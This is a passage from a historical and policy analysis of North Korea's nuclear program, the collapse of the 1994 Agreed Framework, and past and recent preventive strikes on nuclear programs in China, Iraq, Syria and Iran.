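A reasonable estimate is therefore that the agreement prevented 15 to 40 bombs, compared with the one or two that the intelligence agencies thought North Korea might already have had. This overstates the agreement's effect if sanctions or a strike would have stopped the program anyway. But a strike could have started the war that Perry feared, and nobody knew whether sanctions would work.

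### The charge of blackmail

Critics objected that the United States was paying North Korea to keep promises it had already made. North Korea had broken its safeguards obligations, threatened war, and won a promise of oil and two reactors worth billions of dollars. They argued that other governments would learn that a state could profit by building a bomb program and then offering to stop, while states that had obeyed the treaty got nothing.

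The events of 1998 gave the agreement's critics more evidence. North Korea threatened to abandon the agreement when the oil was late, demanded $300 million for access to a tunnel, and offered to limit its missile exports in exchange for money. Perry's refusal to pay for missile restraint is hard to reconcile with his defense of the 1994 deal. He distinguished between easing sanctions, which he saw as reducing a threat, and giving "tangible 'rewards'" for good behavior, which he opposed. By that standard, the oil and the reactors looked much more like rewards.

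Defenders replied that the treaty's rules were of little use if no one could enforce them. North Korea could leave the NPT on three months' notice, and the Security Council had not agreed on even mild sanctions. They saw the oil as compensation for power plants that North Korea was giving up, most of them unfinished. They also stressed that North Korea got no large payment at the outset. KEDO shipped the oil in installments and could stop, and it would hold back the key nuclear components until North Korea had accounted for its past nuclear activities. Deming called the oil "a small price to pay" for peace in Korea. By 2004 the United States had given KEDO about $405 million, less than one percent of the $61 billion that the Pentagon had reportedly expected a war to cost.

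The Agreed Framework's defenders have the better case on plutonium. The oil given to North Korea cost little, and the country made no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. The critics were right that the bargain encouraged further demands, though the Americans refused some of them, and North Korea stopped testing long-range missiles without a cash payment. The critics were also right that freezing the listed plants would not end North Korea's interest in the bomb, since it was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment by the late 1990s.

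The freeze also left North Korea able to restart its plants. When Senator Charles Robb asked Deming in 1998 what would happen if the agreement broke down, Deming answered that nobody had dismantled the plants yet, and that "anything that is frozen is capable of being unfrozen."

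## The collapse of the agreement, 2002 to 2003

The Agreed Framework stopped North Korea from making plutonium, but a bomb can also use uranium enriched from the natural 0.7 percent uranium-235 to about 90 percent. In the summer of 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. A year later the freeze on plutonium production was over, the inspectors were gone, and North Korea had separated the plutonium in its 8,000 fuel rods.

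### How enrichment works and why it is easier to hide

Chemists can separate plutonium from the uranium in used fuel because the two are different elements. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers separate them by their small difference in weight. They combine uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas when warmed, and feed the gas into a centrifuge, a tall, narrow cylinder that spins very fast in a vacuum. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge enriches the gas so little, engineers link hundreds or thousands in a cascade. Each stage sends its richer gas to the next stage and its poorer gas back to the previous one.

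Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units. They give uranium with a fraction x of uranium-235 a value per kilogram of V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)). The work needed is the total value of the product and waste minus the total value of the uranium fed in, where each total is the value per kilogram multiplied by the mass. If the waste still contains 0.27 percent uranium-235, a kilogram of the 3.5 percent uranium typical of power reactors takes about 4.6 units, and a kilogram at 90 percent takes about 200. Nearly three-quarters of those 200 units go into reaching 3.5 percent. Making reactor fuel is therefore most of the enrichment work for a bomb, and a plant's operators could do the rest by rearranging the cascades.

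Satellites can spot a working reactor by the heat it gives off, and reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect at a distance. A centrifuge plant gives off little heat, releases almost nothing and fits into an ordinary workshop. In 2010 North Korea showed a centrifuge plant to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The dimensions of its two halls in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) imply that 2,000 centrifuges took up about a quarter of the area of an American football field.

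Centrifuges are harder to build than to hide, because they need very strong alloys, precise bearings and special electrical converters that few countries make. Intelligence agencies therefore look for enrichment programs largely by tracking purchases. These can show that a government wants an enrichment plant, but may not show where the plant is or whether it exists yet.

### The Khan network and the 2002 estimate

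North Korea's main source of centrifuge technology was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had taken centrifuge designs from the European company URENCO in the 1970s. He used them to build Pakistan's enrichment program and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His first model, the P-1, had an aluminum rotor. The P-2, based on a German design, had a rotor of stronger steel that could spin faster and enrich more uranium.

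American analysts suspected that Pakistan was trading centrifuge technology for North Korean missiles, and the NRDC cites a CIA report of June 2002 that traced Pakistani help to 1997. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that North Korea had received a few dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, according to an American intelligence official's testimony reproduced by the blog freekorea.us in *Joe DiTrani on the Not-Quite-Agreed Framework and N. Korea's Uranium Program* (2007). Khan's laboratory also trained North Korean technicians. The machines were valuable as models to copy, but a few dozen would have been almost useless for making bombs. At the output North Korea later claimed for its centrifuges, about four separative work units a year each, two dozen would need some forty years to enrich the 20 kilograms or so of uranium in a simple weapon.

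American analysts had to determine whether North Korea was copying centrifuges in large numbers. At the end of Clinton's presidency, they saw scattered attempts to buy equipment and judged that the work was still research. Kerr's *North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Efforts Shrouded in Mystery* describes how that judgment changed. In June 2002, a formal intelligence estimate stated that North Korea had at least a research project. In July, new information suggested that it was acquiring far more centrifuges than analysts had thought, and by September a memorandum described a production program.

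In November the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps as soon as mid-decade. It dated the start of the centrifuge effort to about 2000. John Bolton, the State Department's arms control chief, put it at about 1998, and Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said North Korea had begun "before the ink was dry" on the 1994 agreement. Kerr found that most of the evidence pointed to a start between 1997 and 1999. If Powell was right, North Korea never meant to give up the bomb. A later start could also mean that the government had grown tired of waiting for its reactors and wanted insurance.

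### Kelly's visit to Pyongyang

George W. Bush became president in January 2001 and ordered a review of policy toward North Korea. That June he offered talks without conditions, but in January 2002 he grouped the country with Iran and Iraq in an "axis of evil." His officials had prepared a "bold approach" of economic and diplomatic benefits for that summer, then shelved it when the new intelligence arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). James Kelly, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, went to Pyongyang on 3 October to demand that North Korea dismantle its enrichment program before any further engagement.

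Vice Foreign Minister Kim Gye Gwan, the first North Korean to hear the accusation, rejected it. The next day Kelly met Kang Sok Ju, who had negotiated the Agreed Framework with Gallucci, and the Americans came away convinced that Kang had admitted everything. Officials in Washington first quoted him as saying, "We have a nuclear weapons program and more," according to the Los Angeles Times article *N. Korea Discloses Secret Nuclear Arms Program*.

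Kang probably never said anything so plain. In *Off the Record on HEU* (2007), Kelly's interpreter, Tong Kim, writes that he heard an admission in "the totality of Kang's statements" rather than in any one sentence. He recalls that Kelly presented no evidence and that nobody discussed how far the program had progressed. North Korea's foreign ministry said on 25 October that Kang had only claimed a right to nuclear weapons and to anything more powerful. In 2003 North Korean officials twice gave slightly different versions of his words. By January 2004 Kim Gye Gwan was again denying that a uranium program existed. Jack Pritchard, a member of Kelly's delegation who had since left the government, answered, "I heard what I heard" (Los Angeles Times, *Ending Crisis Not Urgent for N. Korea, Expert Is Told*).

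Tong Kim's account is persuasive because it is more limited than the official one. He noticed the sudden change from the previous day's denial and thought Kang was using the program as leverage to open a new negotiation. Kelly's recollection supports this. He told the Los Angeles Times that the North Koreans had suggested discussing enrichment after Washington had met their other wishes, which he thought was "upside-down." In 1994 an alarming program had brought North Korea direct talks and a deal, and Kang may have expected the same again.

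### The end of the freeze

Washington made the admission public on 16 October, and on 14 November KEDO announced that it would stop the oil shipments. Five days later, Kelly told reporters that the government had made "no final decisions" about its response, according to a State Department transcript, *Kelly Says U.S. Has Not Made Final Decision on N. Korea* (2002). But the oil was the main thing North Korea received in exchange for the freeze, and its foreign ministry soon pointed to the paragraph of the agreement that linked the oil to the freeze.

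The last cargo arrived on 10 December. Two days later North Korea announced that it would restart Yongbyon. Its workers cut the IAEA's seals on 22 December and began loading fresh fuel into the reactor on 26 December, Froscher writes. The inspectors left on North Korea's orders on 31 December. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It claimed the withdrawal took effect the next day instead of after the required three months, because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal notice with one day left to run.

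By the end of June North Korea had reprocessed the stored rods and recovered enough plutonium for four or five weapons, according to Froscher. Outsiders were unsure of this at the time. In April a North Korean envoy, Ri Gun, told Kelly that his country already had two bombs and had reprocessed enough plutonium for many more. American and South Korean intelligence agencies disputed the reprocessing claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *First U.S., N. Korea Talks End in Confusion*. In October North Korea announced that it would use the plutonium for a "nuclear deterrent." In January 2004 it let Hecker hold a sample in a sealed glass jar. He judged from its warmth and weight that it was probably plutonium, which gives off heat as it decays.

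North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006. The yield was well below the four kilotons that Pyongyang had announced in advance. Hecker and Serbin nevertheless call the test a "game changer" in *Hinge Points*, because North Korea could now present itself as a nuclear power and its engineers had learned from it.

### Why the United States did not strike in 2003

The United States did not attack when North Korea reprocessed the fuel rods in 2003, although Perry had been prepared to risk war to prevent this in 1994.

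The United States was about to invade Iraq. Ashton Carter complained in Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* that "all eyes" were on Baghdad while North Korea restarted its more dangerous program. An attack on Yongbyon would have required the United States to prepare for a second large war just as it was sending forces to the Persian Gulf. Bush said he wanted a diplomatic solution in Korea.

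South Korea's opposition was at least as firm as in 1994. Roh Moo-hyun, who became president in February 2003, publicly promised that there would be no military action against the North while he was in office. According to 38 North, he wrote in his memoir that he talked the Americans out of surgical strikes when they raised the idea. Like Kim Young-sam's story, this is a president's account of his own success. But his public promise meant that Washington could not count on the ally whose army would do most of the fighting. Perry told Frontline, in *The Debate Over How to Deal with North Korea*, that a credible threat of force required South Korea's agreement, and that the two allies were then "quite far" from agreeing.

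The targets were also disappearing. In February 2003 Ashton Carter, relying on news reports, warned the Senate that North Korea was trucking the rods away, but by the autumn he wrote only that it "may have been able to" move them. Even if the reports were right, North Korea still needed a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the rods, and the only known one was the six-story building at Yongbyon. In February an attack on that building could still have kept North Korea from getting the plutonium quickly. By July the plutonium had been separated and was easy to hide, so an attack could have limited only future production.

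A strike could not have targeted the enrichment program, which had started the confrontation, because intelligence officials did not know where it was (Congressional Research Service, 2007). A strike would also have left North Korea with any weapons it had already built. In August 2003 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had made one or two simple bombs and had validated the designs without a full test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Calls N. Korea Nuclear Capable*. This assessment was firmer than the CIA's earlier statements, but the agency did not explain how it knew.

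Even hawks were cautious about a strike. Richard Perle, a member of a Pentagon advisory board, told Frontline that the United States should warn China that the alternative to a peaceful solution was a strike like Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor. Asked whether such a strike would start a war that killed hundreds of thousands, he said that nobody knew, and added that he had not concluded that the United States should attack. Stephen Bosworth, a former ambassador to Seoul, said that Washington had no acceptable military option.

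The danger to Seoul and the South Korean government's refusal to support a strike had restrained the United States in 1994 and would probably have been enough to do so again. By the summer of 2003, a strike would also have achieved much less than in 1994, for the same risk.

### Who was responsible

Perle argued that the agreement itself was the mistake. He repeated the familiar charge that it rewarded blackmail, and added that North Korea was breaking the deal even as the new administration was deciding to stop providing the promised benefits. In 1994 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress that North Korea would continue its weapons program whatever it signed. Bush's officials could also claim that they had kept the agreement, since they supplied oil until they believed North Korea had broken it.

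In *Hinge Points*, a history of the decisions that they think helped North Korea build its arsenal, Hecker and Serbin blame Washington for the end of the Agreed Framework and treat it as the first bad decision. The freeze had kept several bombs' worth of plutonium under inspection, and the uranium program was years from producing anything comparable. Carter made the same comparison in February 2003. The CIA had in effect made it in a November 2002 paper to Congress, which said that if the agreement collapsed, North Korea could recover plutonium for "several more weapons" from the stored rods and restart the reactor to make more. Washington knew of this risk when it stopped the oil shipments.

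Pollack writes in *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* that both countries had abandoned their commitments by the end of 2002. Both had been falling short for years. The promised reactors were years behind schedule, Washington had been slow to ease its trade restrictions, and North Korea had been secretly buying centrifuge parts. Froscher thinks North Korea's continued belligerence did more than anything else to undermine the deal, though he also lists late oil deliveries and the delayed reactors. These failures explain why the agreement had so few defenders in either capital, but not why it ended when it did, since it had survived all of them until Kelly's visit.

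In February 2007 Joseph DeTrani, who coordinated American intelligence on North Korea, told a Senate committee that the agencies had "high confidence" that North Korea had been buying equipment for a production-scale uranium program, but only "mid-confidence" that the program still existed. "Mid-confidence" meant that analysts disagreed or lacked full corroboration, according to AFP's *US Now Uncertain About North Korean Uranium Program* (2007). After an outcry he clarified that every agency had at least moderate confidence that the effort was continuing, as Space War reported in *Spy Agency Defends Intelligence On North Korea Nuclear Program*. He had not withdrawn the charge that North Korea had shopped for a plant, but the claim that it was building one had weakened.

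The distinction matters to the charge of cheating because the 1992 declaration, which the Agreed Framework bound North Korea to carry out, banned enrichment *facilities*. The Agreed Framework never mentioned enrichment. Secret purchases on this scale clearly went against the purpose of the promise. Whether North Korea had also broken the letter of the promise by October 2002 depends on whether it had a facility, and the evidence for that was thin. Selig Harrison, who had long advocated a settlement, argued in *Did North Korea Cheat?* (2005) that Washington had acted on a worst-case reading of inconclusive intelligence.

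On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials led Hecker to a second-floor window at Yongbyon. He had expected to see a few small cascades. Instead he saw what the chief engineer said were 2,000 centrifuges with a capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year. Hecker calculated that they could produce up to two tons of reactor fuel a year or, if reconfigured, up to 40 kilograms of weapons uranium. The control room would not have looked out of place in a modern American plant. On each of his six previous visits to the country, officials had denied having any enrichment program.

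The plant was not the one the CIA had described in 2002. Hecker had been inside the same building in February 2008, when it held equipment for making fuel rods, and the engineers said they had begun converting it in April 2009. Installing 2,000 centrifuges in nineteen months would have required long preparation. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, thought that the machines were copies of the P-2 and that, if the engineers' claims were accurate, North Korea had done better than Iran in less time. Hecker suspected that a similar plant existed elsewhere, since satellites had missed this one in the middle of the most closely watched site in the country. He thought the plant he saw was mainly for reactor fuel, but DeTrani (2013) told the Senate that the United States assessed that this plant and other, undisclosed ones were for weapons.

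The 2010 plant largely supports the claim that North Korea was cheating. North Korea's denials were false, and Kelly was right about its intentions. Forty kilograms of weapons uranium a year is enough for about two bombs, close to the CIA's estimate for a plant that it thought might be running by mid-decade. The first plant that outsiders saw started up in 2010. Unless North Korea was already running a hidden plant, the CIA's estimate of the size was about right, and its start date was about five years too early.

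North Korea broke faith first, but the Bush administration chose the response that did the United States the most harm. It gave up an inspected freeze that was holding back an immediate danger in response to a real but distant one. It could have kept sending oil, at a cost of less than $100 million a year, while it pressed North Korea about the centrifuges. Its defenders can reply that Congress would probably not have kept paying a government it believed had cheated, and that nobody forced North Korea to reprocess the rods. Hecker and Serbin concede that North Korea sometimes sped up its nuclear work when it could have given diplomacy more time. Tong Kim doubted that the outcome would have been different even if Kang had denied everything, because the administration detested the regime and, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, feared that it would pass weapons to terrorists.

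### The arsenal since 2003

Later negotiations repeated the pattern on a smaller scale. Under an agreement of February 2007 North Korea began to disable Yongbyon, but it expelled the inspectors again in 2009. Hecker and Serbin (2021), in *North Korea Hinge Points*, a seminar presentation, give rough estimates of how many bombs North Korea had the material to build when each American president left office:

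| End of administration | Estimated bombs | Nuclear tests during the administration |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 2000 | 0 | 0 |
| George W. Bush, 2008 | 4–6 | 1 |
| Obama, 2016 | About 25 | 4 |
| Trump (first term), 2020 | About 45 | 1 |

The zero for 2000 is disputable, because the CIA believed that North Korea had made one or two bombs from plutonium it separated before 1992. The figures are for bomb material, not finished weapons. Between 2016 and 2020 the total grew by about five bombs' worth a year. Extrapolating from that pace, if it has continued, North Korea would have material for more than 70 bombs by the end of 2026.

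Some recent writers have turned from preventing North Korea's arsenal to living with it. According to an essay in 38 North, Victor Cha, who worked on Korea in George W. Bush's White House, acknowledges in *Foreign Affairs* that American strategy has failed and proposes a framework for managing the threat. The essay describes a memoir by Joel Wit, a former State Department official who worked on the Agreed Framework, as a lament that successive administrations failed to achieve a breakthrough. It disputes both men's explanations and attributes North Korea's success mainly to South Korea's unwillingness to risk a war.

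Hecker and Serbin estimate that in December 2020 North Korea held 25 to 48 kilograms of plutonium and, with great uncertainty, 650 to 900 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. At 5 kilograms of plutonium or 20 of uranium per bomb, that would be enough for five to nine plutonium weapons and 32 to 45 uranium weapons. Most of the arsenal thus appears to depend on uranium enrichment, the program that Kelly went to Pyongyang in 2002 to stop and that North Korea expanded after the inspectors left.

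## Earlier decisions on bombing a nuclear program: China in 1964, Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007

Thirty years before the Yongbyon crisis, the United States considered bombing the nuclear program of China, a much larger rival than North Korea, and decided against it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. In each case the government had to judge what it could destroy, how the other side might hit back, what its allies wanted and how long the damage would last.

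### China, 1963–64

John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s," an adviser recalled, according to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000), a history based on declassified records. He mused to aides about an "anonymous airplane" that could take out the Chinese plants. In July 1963 his officials asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to plan a conventional air attack.

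American analysts misjudged the two main targets they knew of. They believed that Baotou held a small plutonium reactor, but it was built to make uranium compounds for the enrichment process. They also believed that the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far from finished, but it produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1964. China assembled its first test device that August at a third site, Jiuquan, so bombing Baotou and Lanzhou in September would have been too late to stop the first test.

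The Joint Chiefs finished their plan in December 1963. They judged a conventional attack feasible but recommended considering nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. Burr and Richelson think the large number of flights required probably prompted this recommendation. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, had offered commandos instead, but Kennedy had doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou without being shot down.

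In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, weighed these options in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (Johnson, 1964). He estimated that an attack would stop production for "perhaps four to five" years at best. A lasting result would require destroying research laboratories, which could not be identified from photographs, and probably killing the scientists. Otherwise, once China had rebuilt, the United States would have to decide whether to attack again under worse conditions. Johnson thought a hundred commandos might overpower the guards at one plant and do some damage, but would not survive.

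China could not strike the American mainland, but Johnson thought it might well attack Taiwan with conventional weapons. Washington would then have had to choose between a wider war and leaving an ally to face the attack alone. The Soviet Union was formally China's ally, although the two governments were quarreling bitterly. Johnson thought the Soviets were very unlikely to respond militarily to a limited conventional strike, but he did not expect them to promise in advance to stay out.

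The Joint Chiefs had told civilian officials that Soviet cooperation could mean quick Chinese compliance instead of escalation, so Washington sought it. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963 without success. In July, Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Premier Nikita Khrushchev would act against China or accept American action. Khrushchev replied that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained." American officials had discussed arranging an "accidental" bombing with Moscow, according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014). Khrushchev could hardly conspire with Washington against another communist state. He also wanted the United States, in return, to drop a plan that would have given West Germany a share in a NATO nuclear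 force.

Unlike South Korea in 1994, Taiwan wanted an attack on its neighbor's nuclear program, even though it was the ally most exposed to retaliation. Its leaders still hoped to reconquer the mainland, and a Chinese bomb would end that hope. This made Taiwan an awkward partner for the United States, which was trying to avoid the larger war that Taiwan's leaders would have welcomed.

On 15 September 1964 the president's senior advisers concluded that they would rather let China test than take "unprovoked unilateral" military action. They left open the options of attacking if war broke out for other reasons and of approaching Moscow again. President Lyndon Johnson approved this the same day. Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought so little could be done about the test that he did not need to know its date, according to *Memorandum for the Record* (McCone, 1964), by the CIA director. On 25 September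 National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy again approached the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who took a Chinese bomb for granted.

Two days after the president's decision, lower-level planners were still arguing, according to a memorandum by Robert Komer of the White House staff that the State Department later published. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, argued that his colleagues were looking only at the next few years. Soviet power had grown enormously in the fifteen years since the Soviet Union's first bomb test, he said, and in another fifteen years China could have intercontinental missiles. He thought a secret attack on the two plants might delay the Chinese program by two to five years, and that Beijing might prefer to say nothing about it.

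Robert Johnson replied that China was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been in 1949, and that the United States would find it very hard to repeat the attack two or three times. Others worried that Egypt might copy the Americans and bomb Israel's reactor. Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, thought that nuclear weapons had made Moscow more cautious and would do the same to Beijing.

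The low estimate of the threat probably mattered most to the decision. Robert Johnson's first conclusion was that a Chinese bomb did not justify great political damage or high military risks. Kennedy, who had wanted action, faced much the same danger of retaliation but thought the bomb intolerable. Lyndon Johnson was also running for election that November as the candidate of peace, though Burr and Richelson doubt that anyone can establish how much this influenced him.

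The bomb China tested on 16 October used uranium, which surprised American analysts who had expected plutonium. Rowen was right about the missiles, since China fired one of intercontinental range into the Pacific in May 1980. He was also right that China might spread the technology, as it later helped Pakistan build its bomb. He was mostly wrong about China's conduct. It fought Soviet troops on their border in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it used only conventional forces, and the bomb did not lead to a series of attacks on its neighbors.

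By 1969 Moscow was the one asking Washington about attacking China's nuclear plants. Richard Nixon was then beginning the opening to Beijing, which an American attack in 1964 would probably have made impossible. China was also growing stronger, and no later American president had a comparable chance to attack its nuclear program.

### Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor outside Baghdad. It stood above ground, and the French had not yet started it up. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said one reason to strike before startup was that bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material over the city. After the raid Iraq still had the reactor's first fuel, about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that France had already delivered.

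Israel had less to fear from retaliation in 1981 than Washington did in 1964. Iraq was at war with Iran, had no border with Israel, and had no missiles that could reach it. Some of Begin's advisers opposed the raid, partly because it might wreck the new peace with Egypt, but the peace survived. Iraq fired missiles at Israel ten years later, in the Gulf War. Rodman writes in a Times of Israel blog post that at least one was aimed at Israel's reactor but did no harm.

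Israel did not ask its allies before it bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. The United States joined a unanimous Security Council vote condemning the attack and delayed deliveries of F-16s for a few months. France did not rebuild the reactor. The diplomatic consequences were therefore small, and Israel knew that the United States had other reasons to keep supporting it.

In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter used the testimony of Iraqi scientists to challenge the view, common for years, that the raid had kept the bomb from Saddam Hussein. He argued first that the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. Its highly enriched fuel contained too little uranium-238 to produce much plutonium, so Iraq would have had to place natural uranium around the core and later remove it. French technicians and international inspectors would have had a good chance of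 noticing.

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used newer Iraqi sources and found that the raid set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower, more difficult route to the bomb. Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist whom the regime had detained, went back to work that autumn to lead the enrichment effort. Carpenter and Grufman, summarizing her article, quote her view that the most important result was "a transformation and intensification of Iraq's efforts."

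The secret program that inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War relied mainly on electromagnetic separators, a technology the United States had used in World War II. Magnets bend a stream of uranium atoms, and the heavier atoms follow a wider curve. The method uses huge amounts of electricity, but Iraqi engineers could make most of the equipment themselves. They were also working on centrifuges. The inspectors found no sign that Iraq had made more than a few grams of weapons-grade uranium. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Saddam's officials had started a rush project to make one bomb from the fuel of their research reactors, including the French fuel that had survived the 1981 raid.

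The evidence from Iraq weakens both simple accounts of the raid. Without it, inspectors might have kept Osirak from yielding a bomb, but they failed to detect the secret program that came later. If the raid had sped up Iraq's progress, a decade of work by several thousand staff should have produced more than a few grams of fissile material. The raid probably made Saddam want a bomb more but left him with a worse method of building one. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability, and it took a war and intrusive inspections to stop it. Opponents of an attack on Iran continued to cite Osirak as a warning, as Messmer (2024) does in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme*.

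### Syria, 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. American intelligence agencies concluded that it was a graphite reactor like the one at Yongbyon, built with North Korean help. It was nearly complete and, as far as anyone knew, unfueled. It was a single, isolated target, and the Americans had found no reprocessing plant to go with it.

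In 2007, Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked George W. Bush to bomb a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Bush later wrote that his intelligence chiefs were confident the building was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they could not find the other parts of one. Bush proposed exposing the site and demanding inspections. Olmert refused, partly because publicity would have given Syria time to protect the building, and attacked without asking for American approval.

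Syria was a more dangerous enemy than Iraq had been, since it bordered Israel and had missiles that could reach Israeli cities, so Israel said nothing publicly about the strike. A leader who has been publicly humiliated may feel he must retaliate to keep his authority, but if the attacker stays silent, the leader can claim that little happened. President Bashar al-Assad said the Israelis had hit an unused military building, and his government soon bulldozed the remains and put up a new structure on the site.

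Rowen had hoped Beijing would react this way in 1964, but Syria had an unusually strong reason to stay quiet. It had hidden the reactor from the IAEA, so protesting the strike would have meant admitting that it had broken its obligations. The site was also remote, and the raid was over in minutes. Inspectors and journalists had been watching Yongbyon for years, so a strike there could not have been kept secret.

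Secrecy may have mattered less than it seems, though. Assad had not retaliated for an Israeli air raid near Damascus in 2003 either, and Israel's air force was far stronger than his. Syria still did not retaliate after the United States published its evidence in April 2008, including photographs from inside the building. But seven months had passed since the strike by then, so it is hard to tell whether secrecy or military weakness held Syria back.

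Syria never rebuilt the reactor. In 2011 the IAEA judged that the building had very likely been a reactor, and civil war broke out in Syria the same year.

### Statistical studies of attacks

According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, states have targeted nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1941. Most of these attacks came during wars already under way, such as the Iran–Iraq War and the Gulf War. Rodman describes the US bombing of a running reactor in the Gulf War as a first. By 2011 only three attacks had clearly singled out a nuclear program: the Allied sabotage of a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1943 and the strikes on Osirak and al-Kibar.

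Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They tested three explanations: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target, and opposed foreign policies. Their results supported the idea that states attack when they feel greatly threatened. They found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held states back.

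A later team reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and obtained the same estimate for violent conflict, which is nearly three times its standard error. This confirms the arithmetic but does not show whether the result would hold with a different list of cases or a different model.

The finding on retaliation is harder to accept than the finding on threat. The data include attacks that governments considered and then rejected, according to the two researchers' own account on Good Authority, a political science site. Wherever the analysis counts considered and completed attacks together, it treats the rejected attack on China in 1964 and the completed attack on Iraq in 1981 as the same kind of event. Such a test can explain why leaders ask for a strike plan, but it cannot detect whether fear of retaliation stops them from using it. A separate test of that last step would have little power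 to find an effect because there are so few completed attacks.

The evidence on how long attacks delay a weapons program is even thinner. Duck of Minerva, an academic blog, quotes Reiter's conclusion that preventive strikes "generally fail," based on his study of past attacks on chemical and biological programs as well as nuclear ones. American planners in 1964 expected a strike to delay China's program by two to five years. Iraq went ten years without a bomb after the 1981 strike, Syria has never resumed its program, and Germany never built a bomb after the Norwegian sabotage. In all three cases, however, a larger war intervened before anyone could learn how long the damage alone would have delayed the program.

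## The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran had no nuclear weapon when Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025, or when they went to war with it in February 2026. It did have about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. *A condição do Irã para permitir inspeções nucleares da ONU no país*, an article in the Brazilian magazine *Veja*, cites the IAEA for that figure and says the uranium could have yielded up to ten bombs after further enrichment.

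Iran had already done about 99 percent of the work of enriching its 60 percent uranium to 90 percent. A kilogram of 90 percent material takes about 200 separative work units to produce from natural uranium but only about 2.2 from 60 percent, if the operators discard waste at 20 percent. A bomb containing 25 kilograms would therefore need about 56 more units. Two hundred centrifuges with the output North Korea claimed at Yongbyon could supply that in less than four weeks if they ran perfectly. Iran would then still have had to turn the gas into metal and build a weapon.

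Iran's stock of enriched uranium had grown after its 2015 agreement with six powers broke down. Under the agreement, Iran had limited enrichment to 3.67 percent and accepted close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Donald Trump took the United States out of it in 2018, although the inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then enriched further and cooperated less with the IAEA. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's director of national intelligence, told Congress that American agencies did not think Iran was building a bomb. Both attacks were therefore preventive, though Israel's defense minister called the second "pre-emptive."

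### The strikes of June 2025

Trump opened new talks with Iran in April 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time since 2005. Israel attacked the next day, two days before the sixth round of talks was due. Its forces killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists, destroyed air defenses and bombed the enrichment complex at Natanz.

Israel could not do the same to Fordow, an enrichment plant under about 80 meters of rock, because only the United States had a bomb heavy enough to try. On 22 June seven American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen of these 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz. A submarine also fired cruise missiles at Isfahan, where Iran processed uranium before and after enrichment and kept some of its stock in tunnels.

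Iran responded to the American raid by firing missiles at a US base in Qatar. It gave warning first, and nobody died. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June. The war had killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and 28 in Israel. According to 38 North, Israel had attacked even though its assessments on the eve of the campaign projected far heavier civilian casualties in Israel.

### How long the damage would last

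Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the program. Within two weeks, officials had published or leaked estimates that the strikes had delayed it by anywhere from a few months to many years.

| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked preliminary assessment | 24 June 2025 | A few months |
| John Ratcliffe, CIA director | 25 June 2025 | Key sites destroyed, years to rebuild them |
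| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June 2025 | Many years |
| Rafael Grossi, IAEA director general | Late June 2025 | Some enrichment possible again within months |
| Pentagon spokesman | 2 July 2025 | One to two years, probably nearer two |

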